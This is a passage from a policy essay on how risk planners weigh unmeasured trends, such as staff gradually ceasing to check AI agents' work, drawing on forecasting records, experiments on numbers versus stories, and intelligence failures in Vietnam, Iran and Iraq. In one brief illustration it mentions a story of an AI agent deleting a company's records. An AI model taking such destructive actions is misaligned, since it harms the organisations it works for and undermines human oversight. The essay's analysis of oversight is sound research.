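By the autumn of 2026 the errors were larger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most of his fellow panellists gave. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems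 in September 2026.

Todd was writing for readers with a strong interest in fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the forecasting errors he describes are large, and they include his own. He also reports that most forecasters correctly took the cautious view that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

The British government used the narrative method and made the same error. In both of its slow scenarios, AI systems in 2030 outperform experts in fields such as software and cybersecurity, but mathematics is not listed among those fields, and the systems remain poor at producing novel insights. Within four months, OpenAI had published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and AI had solved hundreds of other open questions in mathematics. *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario with dates and quantities, has done better.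 Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, making it one of the more accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions about world events, but that questions about AI itself remain an exception. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

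### Comparing the records

The success rates of these scans are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The conservation panel was right about 33% or 73% of its issues, and it was counted as right if a topic became important. The Spanish scan was right about 31%, and it was counted as right if an agency wrote a report. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, or 48% full hits. A hit meant that a specific claim came true within a year.

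A scanner can name "microplastic pollution" without specifying how much, where or by when. A forecaster who predicts revenue of $16 billion has failed if it reaches $30 billion, despite being right that it would grow quickly. The conservation panel gave no quantities, so it can't be scored the way the 2025 forecasters were. The forecasters would have done very well under the panel's standard, since nearly every quantity they expected to rise did rise.

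The questions differ as well. Alexander points out that prediction markets can only cover observable events, because the organisers have to know whom to pay. Anyone who grades forecasts faces the same limit, so the published record of numerical forecasting is almost entirely about trends that have an indicator. It cannot show how well people would judge trends without one. Planners also need answers to conditional questions, such as whether people would check more of their agents' work if companies had to keep logs. About a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and researchers are still working out how to test them properly.

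Results also depend on who takes part. The people who answered the 2025 survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while the panel that Todd joined later that year was far too low on the same test for 2026. Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose broader views to believe. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no significant correlation between its participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Officials can't determine whether a gradual loss of oversight is serious by asking whoever best predicted test scores.

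The most serious obstacle is that few scans or risk registers record what was rejected. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that medical scans have no standard guidance on how to report the way they identify, select and prioritise technologies. Without a record of the rejected topics, nobody can calculate how many important ones a scan missed. Suppose a panel considers 60 issues and publishes 15, of which 11 prove important. If 3 of the 45 rejected issues also prove important, the panel caught 11 out of 14, or 79%. If 20 of them do, it caught 11 out of 31, or 35%. If the panel reviewed only its 15 published issues ten years later, the review would be equally favourable in both cases.

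## Experiments on how people weigh numbers and stories

Officials who admit an unmeasured trend may still give it too little weight when they compare it with trends that have figures. They could also give it too much, because a good story is persuasive and easy to remember. Psychologists and economists have tested both possibilities in controlled experiments, mostly on members of the public but sometimes on serving officials.

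### Choices in which only one attribute has a number

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people favour whatever someone has counted. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants, who usually chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly selected which of the two attributes to show as a number, and showed the other in words, letters, symbols or a bar graph. The options stayed the same, so a consistent difference in choices had to come from the format.

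In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. The others saw the ratings as figures, 3.0 and 5.0, and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6% of people who saw numeric ratings, but only 33.0% of those who saw numeric prices. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to favor the option that is better on the numeric attribute *quantification fixation*.

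They found the same effect in several other settings. The table shows how many participants chose a particular option. The first figure is for when the attribute on which that option was better appeared as a number, and the second is for when the attribute on which it was worse appeared as a number.

| Option chosen | Better attribute as a number | Worse attribute as a number | Difference (points) |
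|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive, higher-rated hotel | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Better-connected conference site | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Engineer more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker with the better mathematics score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity with the better finance score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
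| The same charity (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |
| More beneficial public project | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| The same project, with awkward fractions | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 |

The public-works experiment comes closest to government planning. Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to imagine voting on part of their city's budget by choosing between two projects, each of which would build a park in a neighbourhood that had none. One scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the opposite scores. When the benefit scores were shown as numbers and the efficiency scores as bars, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park. When the formats were swapped, 75.0% did. This was the smallest effect in the eight main experiments, and most people preferred the more beneficial park either way. A bias of that size could decide a close vote but would rarely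 overturn a strong preference.

Chang and colleagues think people rely on numbers because they are easy to compare. People can quickly see that 75 is 50 more than 25, but judging the difference between two bars takes more effort. To test this, they rewrote the scores as awkward fractions for some participants in the public-works experiment, with 51/68 in place of 75/100 and 23/92 in place of 25/100. The numbers then lost their advantage, as the last row of the table shows.

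In the national sample, people who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the bias, but skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Officials who work on risk registers are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so their experience may not protect them from it.

Another possible explanation is that people might take a number as a sign of importance, assuming that if somebody counted something, it must matter. Chang and colleagues tested this in *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*. They told 500 people that they would see restaurant listings with either cost or distance shown as a number, and asked which of the two mattered more. Cost mattered more to 72.4% of people when it was going to be the number, and to 76.4% when distance was. If numbers signalled importance, the first percentage should have been clearly higher.

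The result makes that explanation unlikely for restaurants, although the test could rule out only differences of more than about 10 percentage points. Diners also know how much they care about price before they read a listing. An official reading about an unfamiliar hazard has less prior knowledge to draw on, and might still take a figure as a sign that somebody considered it serious.

The number does not have to be precise either. In another supplementary experiment, 1,600 people chose between a cheaper restaurant and a closer one. The format changed their choices by about 20 points, whether the number was exact, such as $15, or a range, such as $10 to $20. A planner might therefore draw more attention to a loss of oversight by attaching even a wide range to it, even if no evidence supported the range.

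### From hotels to risk registers

In most of these experiments, both options had a number for the same attribute, such as the price of a hotel. On a risk register, one hazard may have figures for everything while another has none, so the experiments do not directly show that officials would neglect the one without figures.

The experiments apply more closely to a choice about a single hazard when only the costs are given in numbers. Suppose a company is deciding whether to keep paying people to check its AI agents' work. The checks cost $500,000 a year, and the stated benefit is that staff "remain able to notice and correct serious mistakes". Quantification fixation would make managers more likely to cut the checks than if both the cost and the benefit were described in words. The bias could then contribute to the decline in checking, as well as to planners' neglect of that decline.

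The experiment on promoting an engineer suggests that mixing formats causes the trouble. One candidate was more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the company. When both attributes were in numbers, 27.9% of participants chose the first candidate. When both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference small enough to be chance. When one attribute was in numbers and the other in words, the share rose to 44.2% or fell to 21.8%, depending on which attribute was in numbers. An office that described every risk in words might therefore weigh them about as evenly as one that scored every risk. Britain keeps its scored emergencies and its unscored chronic risks in separate documents, but a minister who divides money between the two kinds of risk still has to compare the two formats.

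The participants in that experiment had equally good information in both formats, because the researchers told them that "likely" meant 70%. Planners usually know less about an unmeasured trend than about a measured one, so they have good reason to give it somewhat less weight. Quantification fixation would lead them to discount it further than the evidence justifies. The experiments cannot show how much further, because the researchers removed the difference in evidence to isolate the effect of format.

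### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Stories can also bias judgment. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found it among 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. They asked one group to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates.

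The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction, and officials who read one scenario at a time have the same problem.

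The rule they broke is simple. If *A* and *B* are two events, then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*).

The last term cannot exceed 1, so adding *B* can never make the story more likely, and usually makes it less so. Take the narrative entry about people losing the habit of checking AI agents, with invented probabilities for each step:

| Step in the story | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of the whole story so far |
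|---|---|---|
| Staff check a smaller share of agents' actions | 70% | 70% |
| Managers move reviewers to other work | 60% | 42% |
| Recruits never learn to judge the work | 60% | 25% |
| A serious error spreads before anyone notices | 50% | 13% |

Each step is at least as likely as not once the earlier ones have happened, but the whole story has only about a one in eight chance of happening. An official who finds each step plausible could easily admit the trend based on a sequence that probably won't occur.

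But an official would also be wrong to reject the hazard because this sequence is unlikely. A serious error could instead spread because the agents work too fast for anyone to follow or an automatic monitor fails. If three independent routes to the same harm each had a 13% chance, the chance of at least one would be about a third. Planners therefore need to estimate the probability of the harm by any route, and use the detailed story to understand how one route works.

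Tversky and Kahneman also found that asking for counts instead of percentages partly remedies the fallacy. In a question about heart disease, about two-thirds of participants committed it when they estimated percentages, but only a quarter did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A panel could likewise consider 100 companies and ask how many would have staff who stopped checking the work, and how many of those would have nobody left who could judge it.

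### What people remember the next day

Officials rarely decide as soon as they read the evidence, so it matters what they remember. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that statistics changed people's beliefs more than stories at first, but that the effect of statistics faded by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for stories. At those rates, a story with only 40% of a statistic's initial influence would have about as much influence as the statistic the next day, since 0.40 × 0.68 is roughly 0.27, the share of its initial effect that the statistic keeps.

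In the main experiment described in a 2022 draft by Graeber and colleagues, participants guessed whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product they received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive. For another they read a single review with a description, such as a diner's complaint about stale fish and a rude waiter. For a third they received no further information. They guessed immediately and again a day later, and their chance of winning $30 depended on their accuracy. They received no new information in between, so any change in their guesses came from memory.

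Participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases when it was a statistic and 39% when it was a story. Among those who remembered correctly, the gap between the effects of statistics and stories almost disappeared. The gap grew as participants had to remember more products, which is a concern for a minister with dozens of risks to consider. Participants remembered statistics longer if they imagined a typical review when they first saw the figures. They forgot stories faster when the stories were similar, so several similar warnings about AI may be less memorable than a single one.

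Planners can reread a register, which should reduce the effect. They have more trouble disregarding a story that turns out to be wrong. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 participants judged fictional companies from one analyst's recommendation, with or without a supporting story. They then learned that some of the recommendations were about a different company and therefore irrelevant. These still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point without a story and 4.2 points with one.

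The effect is modest, but there should have been none. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false recommendation alone. About a third of the average effect came from people who denied that the story had influenced them. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared. Officials could therefore ask for case reports in neutral language, though people might not remember these for as long as they remember stories.

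People who bring a hazard to a planning office usually want the office to act, and this affects how they describe it. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that an incentive to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to describe an estimate in words instead of numbers. In one of the two experiments, academic researchers wrote to policymakers about research findings. Senders exaggerated more in words than in numbers, and their readers were persuaded. Policymakers Lab's summary of the research, also titled *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, links the choice of words over numbers to people's discomfort with lying. These findings are some of the best experimental support for asking advocates for a number, even a rough one, because they find it harder to exaggerate in numbers.

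### Security officials and probabilities in numbers

Some officials worry that a numerical probability will make a guess look like a scientific finding and encourage rash decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public.

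Participants read about a possible hostage rescue, a drone strike or military aid to local forces. For example, some read that success was "likely", while others read that the chance of success was 65%. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

Seeing numbers instead of words did not make participants more rash on average. Among 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In the main sample of 208 officials, who considered all three situations, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the public it was 0.45 points lower, a clear difference. The main sample and the public were also more willing to wait when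 they saw numbers.

Part of this caution may have come from a mismatch between the words and the numbers. In the hostage scenario, Friedman and colleagues matched "unlikely" with a 35% chance of harming civilians. Earlier research that they cite found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" about 69% and "very likely" about 85%. Officials who read the words that way would have seen a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of harming civilians. Those who read the numbers saw 52% (0.65 × 0.80) and 35%, so they had more reason to hesitate. Words may also cause other problems. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found in *Words or Numbers?* that ambiguous phrases interfered with decisions even beyond errors in translating them into numbers, and they recommend numerical probabilities where possible.

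It is unclear what the caution would mean for an unmeasured AI trend. Waiting was the careful choice in the scenarios because acting meant risking lives, but with loss of oversight, waiting could be the greater risk. If officials reacted the same way, a numerical estimate would make them less willing to regulate but more willing to pay for a survey. That would suit a planner who wanted to admit the trend for research first.

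In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had participants produce estimates themselves by judging the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Officials who answered in percentages gave too many extreme answers, and their Brier scores were 14% worse than those of officials who chose from seven phrases such as "very likely". Among the more accurate half of the officials, the format made no significant difference. The usefulness of an indicator requirement that accepts expert estimates therefore depends a good deal on which experts supply them.

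### Officials who see too many threats

A much larger study suggests that officials are overconfident whether they use numbers or words. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Those who answered in words did little better, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

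The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110%.

This could matter a lot for admission standards, because officials normally ask how likely a hazard is and seldom ask how likely it is that nothing will happen. If they ask only whether people are losing oversight of AI agents, the estimate may be too high, whether it is given in numbers or in words. The bias would also inflate estimates for measured hazards, but officials can use past readings to correct those. For an unmeasured trend, a simple precaution is to ask a second group how likely it is that oversight is stable or improving, and check whether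 the two groups' probabilities add up to about 100 percent.

Training also helped. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is still worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. But these were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition. When officials compile a risk register, they have more time and outside experts challenge their estimates, which may correct some of the errors.

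### How the biases might combine

The biases could affect the same trend at different stages. In a meeting where officials compare hazards on paper, quantification fixation would favour those with figures. A week later, a minister without the papers may remember the story of an AI agent that deleted a company's records and forget the fraud statistics. The conjunction fallacy and the tendency to agree with the question would also favour a well-described hazard.

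These biases probably don't cancel out. The stories that stayed in people's memories were about particular events, such as a bad meal. Slow changes such as loss of oversight and norm shifts therefore lack both the figures that help in a meeting and the incidents that people remember afterwards. A sudden AI disaster makes a much better story, so a planning office that relied on narratives might admit dramatic AI hazards too readily and still neglect the slow ones. This inference is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it.

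None of these experiments tested people who plan for AI using a real register. The participants in the experiments on quantification fixation were members of the public, and the officials in Friedman's studies judged military operations and world affairs. Researchers could test this by giving officials real register entries and randomly choosing which ones include a number. They would need about 300 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the public-works experiment. Few governments employ that many people to plan for AI, but Friedman recruited three times the combined total through four military colleges, which included the survey in their students' courses.

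## Cases from intelligence analysis

Intelligence archives can sometimes show what experiments can't, which is how officials treat uncounted evidence when their own plans depend on it. The archives can do this because the US government has released many old estimates along with the cables and memos in which analysts argued about them. In Vietnam, officials left out people they said they could not count. In Iran, analysts trusted a story about the Shah that they had no timely way to test, and in Iraq they accepted one built on weak sources.

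### Watching for the steps before an attack

Military analysts developed a form of indicator-based scanning to detect attacks that an enemy is trying to hide. Cynthia Grabo set out the method for her fellow American analysts in *Anticipating Surprise*. The government published the book in 2002, about three decades after she wrote the first classified version.

Analysts begin by imagining the attack and working out what the enemy would have to do beforehand. An army preparing to invade might cancel leave, call up reservists, empty hospital beds and move ammunition towards the border. Analysts list these steps, look for each one, and compare what they find with the enemy's normal behaviour. Many of these warning indicators are events that either have or haven't happened, rather than quantities.

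INSA's *Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* adapts the method for companies facing cyberattacks. Staff first describe a scenario they anticipate, then "decompose" it into indicators they can monitor continuously, and rehearse their countermeasures.

Warning signs are hard to combine because they may not be independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack this month is 2%, and that a certain sign appears before 80% of attacks but also in 20% of quiet months. Seeing it raises the chance to about 8%. Three such signs, if independent, would raise it to 57%. But if all three come from the same training exercise, together they raise the chance little more than one would, and an analyst who counts them separately will raise a false alarm.

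A planner could list what companies would probably do as people stopped checking AI agents, such as moving reviewers to other jobs or no longer teaching recruits to do the work by hand. An observer could spot either step at a single company without a survey. There is no secret order of events to uncover, because nobody is planning to make people stop checking.

According to the introductory pages of Grabo's book, a warning does not exist until the policymaker knows that he has been warned, and accurate warnings have most often come from a minority viewpoint. This doesn't show that minority views are reliable, since people tend to forget the minority warnings that proved wrong. A CIA paper on surprise lists reasons analysts hesitate to warn, including fear of crying wolf, upsetting the group's consensus and annoying superiors.

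### Vietnam: the people left out of the count

The United States fought in Vietnam largely by attrition, hoping to inflict losses that the enemy could not endure. Estimates of enemy strength were therefore crucial to judging whether the Americans were winning, as the historian Edwin Moïse explains. The American military command in Saigon (MACV) kept the official count, called an order of battle.

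The rules for this count amounted to a strict indicator requirement. According to the CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (1975), analysts added an enemy unit only when the evidence met rigid criteria, such as captured prisoners or a certain number of official documents from its headquarters. The agency noted that such a count would always be conservative and tend to lag behind events. An "estimate" of enemy forces allowed analysts to fill known gaps with reasoned judgement, and usually gave a much higher figure.

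In December 1966, CIA analyst Samuel Adams concluded from captured documents that the enemy had about 600,000 people in South Vietnam. Many of his colleagues thought 500,000 was more accurate. MACV's total in May 1967 was 292,000. That summer the agencies tried to agree on figures for a joint estimate, and in September they sent a team to Saigon to settle them. The table gives the rival figures as the CIA later set them out.

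| Group | Washington's August draft | MACV | Final estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and local forces | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Political cadre | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | No figure | No figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

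The two sides nearly agreed on the numbers for the main and local forces. The midpoint of the total fell by about 145,000 between the August draft and the final estimate. Of that drop, 120,000 came from the decision to give no figure for the irregulars, so most of it came from changing who was admitted into the total rather than from counting the same people differently.

MACV's officers argued that the irregulars were hard to categorise, that there was little solid intelligence about them, and that they did not matter much militarily. Some people at the CIA found this reasonable. R. Jack Smith, who headed its analysts, later said that the agency's higher figure rested on "spongy" evidence.

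The officers also had a political reason. The CIA's history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, by former officer Harold Ford, quotes a cable from George Carver, who led the Washington team. Carver had concluded that MACV's staff were under orders not to let the total exceed 300,000, apparently because a higher figure would bring criticism from the press. Robert Komer, a senior official in Saigon, told him that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". The colonel in charge of MACV's order of battle privately said he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but could not accept it.

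Carver gave way after three days. Ford could not establish whether the CIA's director had ordered him to, and the agency denied it in 1975. Both accounts come from the CIA, which was a party to the dispute, but several military officers later admitted that the ceiling was artificial. The count in Saigon did not limit what interested parties could claim, as numbers are supposed to, because the officials who controlled it could also decide whom to include.

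### What the final estimate put into words

The finished estimate that the CIA (1967) issued on 13 November described the uncounted groups in several paragraphs. The self-defence forces were villagers of all ages, many of them women, who served part time. They were mostly unarmed and only partly trained. They built bunkers, warned of approaching troops, defended their villages and inflicted casualties on allied forces. The secret self-defence forces gathered intelligence in areas the enemy did not fully control. The "Assault Youth" served full time and mainly moved supplies, often on the battlefield. Some later joined the regular units.

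The analysts wrote that they could not confidently estimate the current size of these groups. They cited documents suggesting that the self-defence forces had about 150,000 people in early 1966, and added that the groups had shrunk since then. They estimated the military force alone at 223,000 to 248,000, and the CIA stated that the whole organisation was "of course considerably greater".

Leaving out the irregulars also made the remaining figures misleading in one respect. The analysts acknowledged that the enemy's reported military losses included some irregulars, although the military total included none. Suppose, with invented figures, that the counted force recruits 10,000 people a month and the enemy loses 12,000, of whom 3,000 are irregulars. An official who subtracts all the losses to judge a war of attrition will think the counted force is shrinking by 2,000 a month, when it is actually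 growing by 1,000.

The new categories also made enemy forces appear to be shrinking. The previous year's estimate was 285,000 to 305,000 troops. The analysts explained that they had changed the categories, but MACV still announced a drop from 285,000 to 242,000. Ford concludes that caveats deep in the document could not outweigh the figures at the front. He had no way to test this, but the experiments on quantification fixation, in which people favoured whichever attribute had a number, make it plausible.

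### What the Tet offensive showed

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacking towns and bases throughout South Vietnam. In two days they struck Saigon and 39 of the 44 provincial capitals. Moïse argues that the US government's optimistic publicity campaign of 1967 had left the country unprepared for an offensive of this size.

The offensive suggests, but may not prove, that the irregulars should have been counted. Ford writes that local and irregular forces played a large part in it, and that they used radios so little that intercepted signals could not reveal its full size or targets. On 15 February, about two weeks after the attacks began, Carver's office told the CIA's director that MACV's bookkeeping had a built-in bias towards underestimating the enemy.

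The offensive did not establish how many people the enemy had, because 300,000 could have attacked just as many towns. Adams and Carver drew opposite conclusions from it. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to keep up the attacks showed that the agreed figures had been about right.

Officials were also surprised for reasons that had little to do with the count. In November and December, CIA analysts in Saigon sent three assessments, based on captured documents and prisoners' accounts, warning that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive. Analysts at headquarters disagreed with this narrative of the enemy's intentions because they wrongly expected a continued, patient war of attrition. Carver forwarded the second assessment to the White House with a note that its assumptions seemed questionable.

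MACV kept its low count, but *Reconsidering 1968 Tet Offensive* reports that Westmoreland and his staff still concluded from the incoming intelligence that a major enemy effort was probable. He moved some units closer to Saigon just in time. Counting the irregulars would have made it harder for the White House to claim that the enemy was fading, but it probably wouldn't have revealed when or where the attack would come.

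### Iran: a belief that events could not disprove in time

In August 1978, a CIA study concluded that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. At the end of October, according to MuckRock's *Declassified CIA memo shows how long it took*, President Carter's national security adviser was still asking the CIA who the Shah's opponents were and what they wanted. In November, Carter complained about the quality of political intelligence. The Shah fled five months after the August study.

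*Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) examined the CIA's work on Iran from mid-1977 to early November 1978. Robert Jervis, a political scientist and consultant to the agency, was the main author and later published the review in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He found that analysts had underrated religion partly because they expected its influence to fade as the country modernised. They also knew little about how the clergy reached their followers, and did not study the recorded sermons of Ayatollah Khomeini that were circulating in Iran.

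The review opens with a precedent from 1892, when a British diplomat remarked that the mullahs could lead a large protest only because discontent was widespread. According to *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, the Shah himself strengthened the clergy's position by suppressing every other part of the opposition.

Jervis traced much of the analysts' calm to the assumption that the Shah would crack down if matters became serious. This was plausible, since the Shah had a large army and a feared secret police. But it meant that as long as he held back, analysts could infer that he was not in serious trouble. Only his fall could clearly disprove that inference, and by then a warning would be useless.

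Bayes' rule shows how strongly this assumption affects the conclusion:

P(serious | no crackdown) = P(no crackdown | serious) × P(serious) / P(no crackdown)

An analyst might start with a 50% estimate that the crisis is serious. If she believes the Shah would crack down in 90% of serious crises and 10% of minor ones, his restraint lowers her estimate to 10%. If she believes he would crack down in only 20% of serious crises and 10% of minor ones, the same restraint lowers it only to 47%. The Shah was secretly ill with cancer and alternated between force and concessions. He declared martial law in Tehran in September, and soldiers shot protesters, but he never carried out the sustained repression that analysts expected.

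Requiring an indicator would not have prevented the problem in Iran. Analysts could have counted strikes, demonstrations and deaths, but their account of the Shah made rising numbers seem less alarming than they were. The same reasoning could easily mislead AI planners. If they assume that a real loss of oversight would soon cause a disaster, they will take each quiet month as good news, even if people are checking AI systems less and less. To avoid this, they would need to name a sign of lost oversight that should appear well before a disaster.

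The House Intelligence Committee also investigated. It had previously criticised how the agencies managed warning, and largely in response, the director created a new post, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Jervis thought analysts should have warned that the Shah might fall, but he did not think the evidence would have let them predict it confidently, even with better analysis.

### Iraq: a convincing story with a number attached

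In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Investigators found no stockpiles, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

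The account of Iraq's weapons programmes was coherent. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden its programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, and bought equipment that a weapons programme could use. Analysts treated these facts as parts of one pattern and took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. As with the Shah, they interpreted evidence against their assumption in a way that preserved it, but this time they overestimated the danger.

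A Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts base a new judgement on earlier uncertain ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Three independent judgements that are each 80% likely to be right have only a 51% chance of all being right.

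A presidential commission found in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had based the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories almost entirely on the account of one defector, a German intelligence source codenamed Curveball, who turned out to be inventing his story. The commission also found that analysts had effectively reversed the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. It found no case in which political pressure had changed the analysis, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry found in 2004 that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was.

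"Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction," the 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate, says there was little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, yet puts it at between 100 and 500 tonnes. That range would have met a loose indicator requirement, but it was a guess, and expressing it in numbers did not improve the evidence.

A stricter requirement might have helped, because UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the war without finding stockpiles. The suspicion was a good reason to send inspectors but much too weak to justify an invasion.

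### Why failures cannot give a failure rate

The three cases are famous because something went badly wrong. Governments rarely commission long studies of estimates that turned out to be right, so we can learn much more from these histories about the habits of analysts who failed than about how often the same habits lead to success.

Suppose an agency produces 1,000 estimates and ten become notorious failures, nine of which rest on an untested assumption. If 300 of the 1,000 estimates rest on such an assumption, the failure rate is 3% for those and about 0.1% for the rest, so untested assumptions look dangerous. If 900 do, the rate is 1% for both groups, and the assumptions make no difference. An investigator who reads only the ten failures sees the same evidence in both cases. Jervis made a similar criticism of the Iraq inquiries, which rarely compared the failed estimate with successful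 ones.

Investigators also know the outcome. The official review of the Tet warnings blamed a "blare of background noise", which is easy to filter out once everyone knows which reports were true.

Individual cases can still disprove a general claim. The Iraq case shows that a false hazard can be accepted even when it has a figure attached. The Iran case shows that a narrative can hide a danger even while people are protesting about it in the streets. Vietnam is the only case of the three in which a dispute over whether a group could be counted demonstrably kept it out of a total, and even there the politics cannot be separated from the evidence. A planner cannot learn from three cases chosen in this way whether an indicator requirement would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

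### The rules American analysts now follow

The National Intelligence University notes that the 2002 estimate on Iraq was among those that used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring the agencies to evaluate whether their reports express uncertainty properly. The standards that followed are in *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, they date from 2007, and the director approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023.

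Analysts must describe how good their sources are and say which statements are intelligence and which are their own assumptions or judgements. If an important assumption fills a gap, they should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their conclusion. They must also consider alternative explanations.

The directive separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and each standard term for it has a range, such as 20–45% for "unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might call a coup unlikely with high confidence if she has years of good reporting, or with low confidence if she has only one source. Under the directive, analysts should not put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers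 confuse them.

Intelligence analysis has a standard for admitting unmeasured claims. An analyst can make a judgement without an indicator or from a weak source, but must tell the reader how weak the source is. Each likelihood term commits the analyst to a numerical range, so someone can later check whether events called "likely" happened as often as that range implies.

Such rules would have exposed part of the problem in Iraq, where readers could not easily see how much the analysis depended on Curveball. In the Iranian case, an analyst who had to name an indicator that would change her mind might have noticed that the only one available was the Shah's fall. The rules would have helped less in Vietnam, where analysts had already explained plainly why they could not count the irregulars and why the total was too low, which is close to what the directive now requires.

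### How accurate the forecasts are

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that were not chosen because they had failed. The forecasts came from a Canadian government unit whose analysts assigned numerical probabilities to their judgements. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the probabilities implied.

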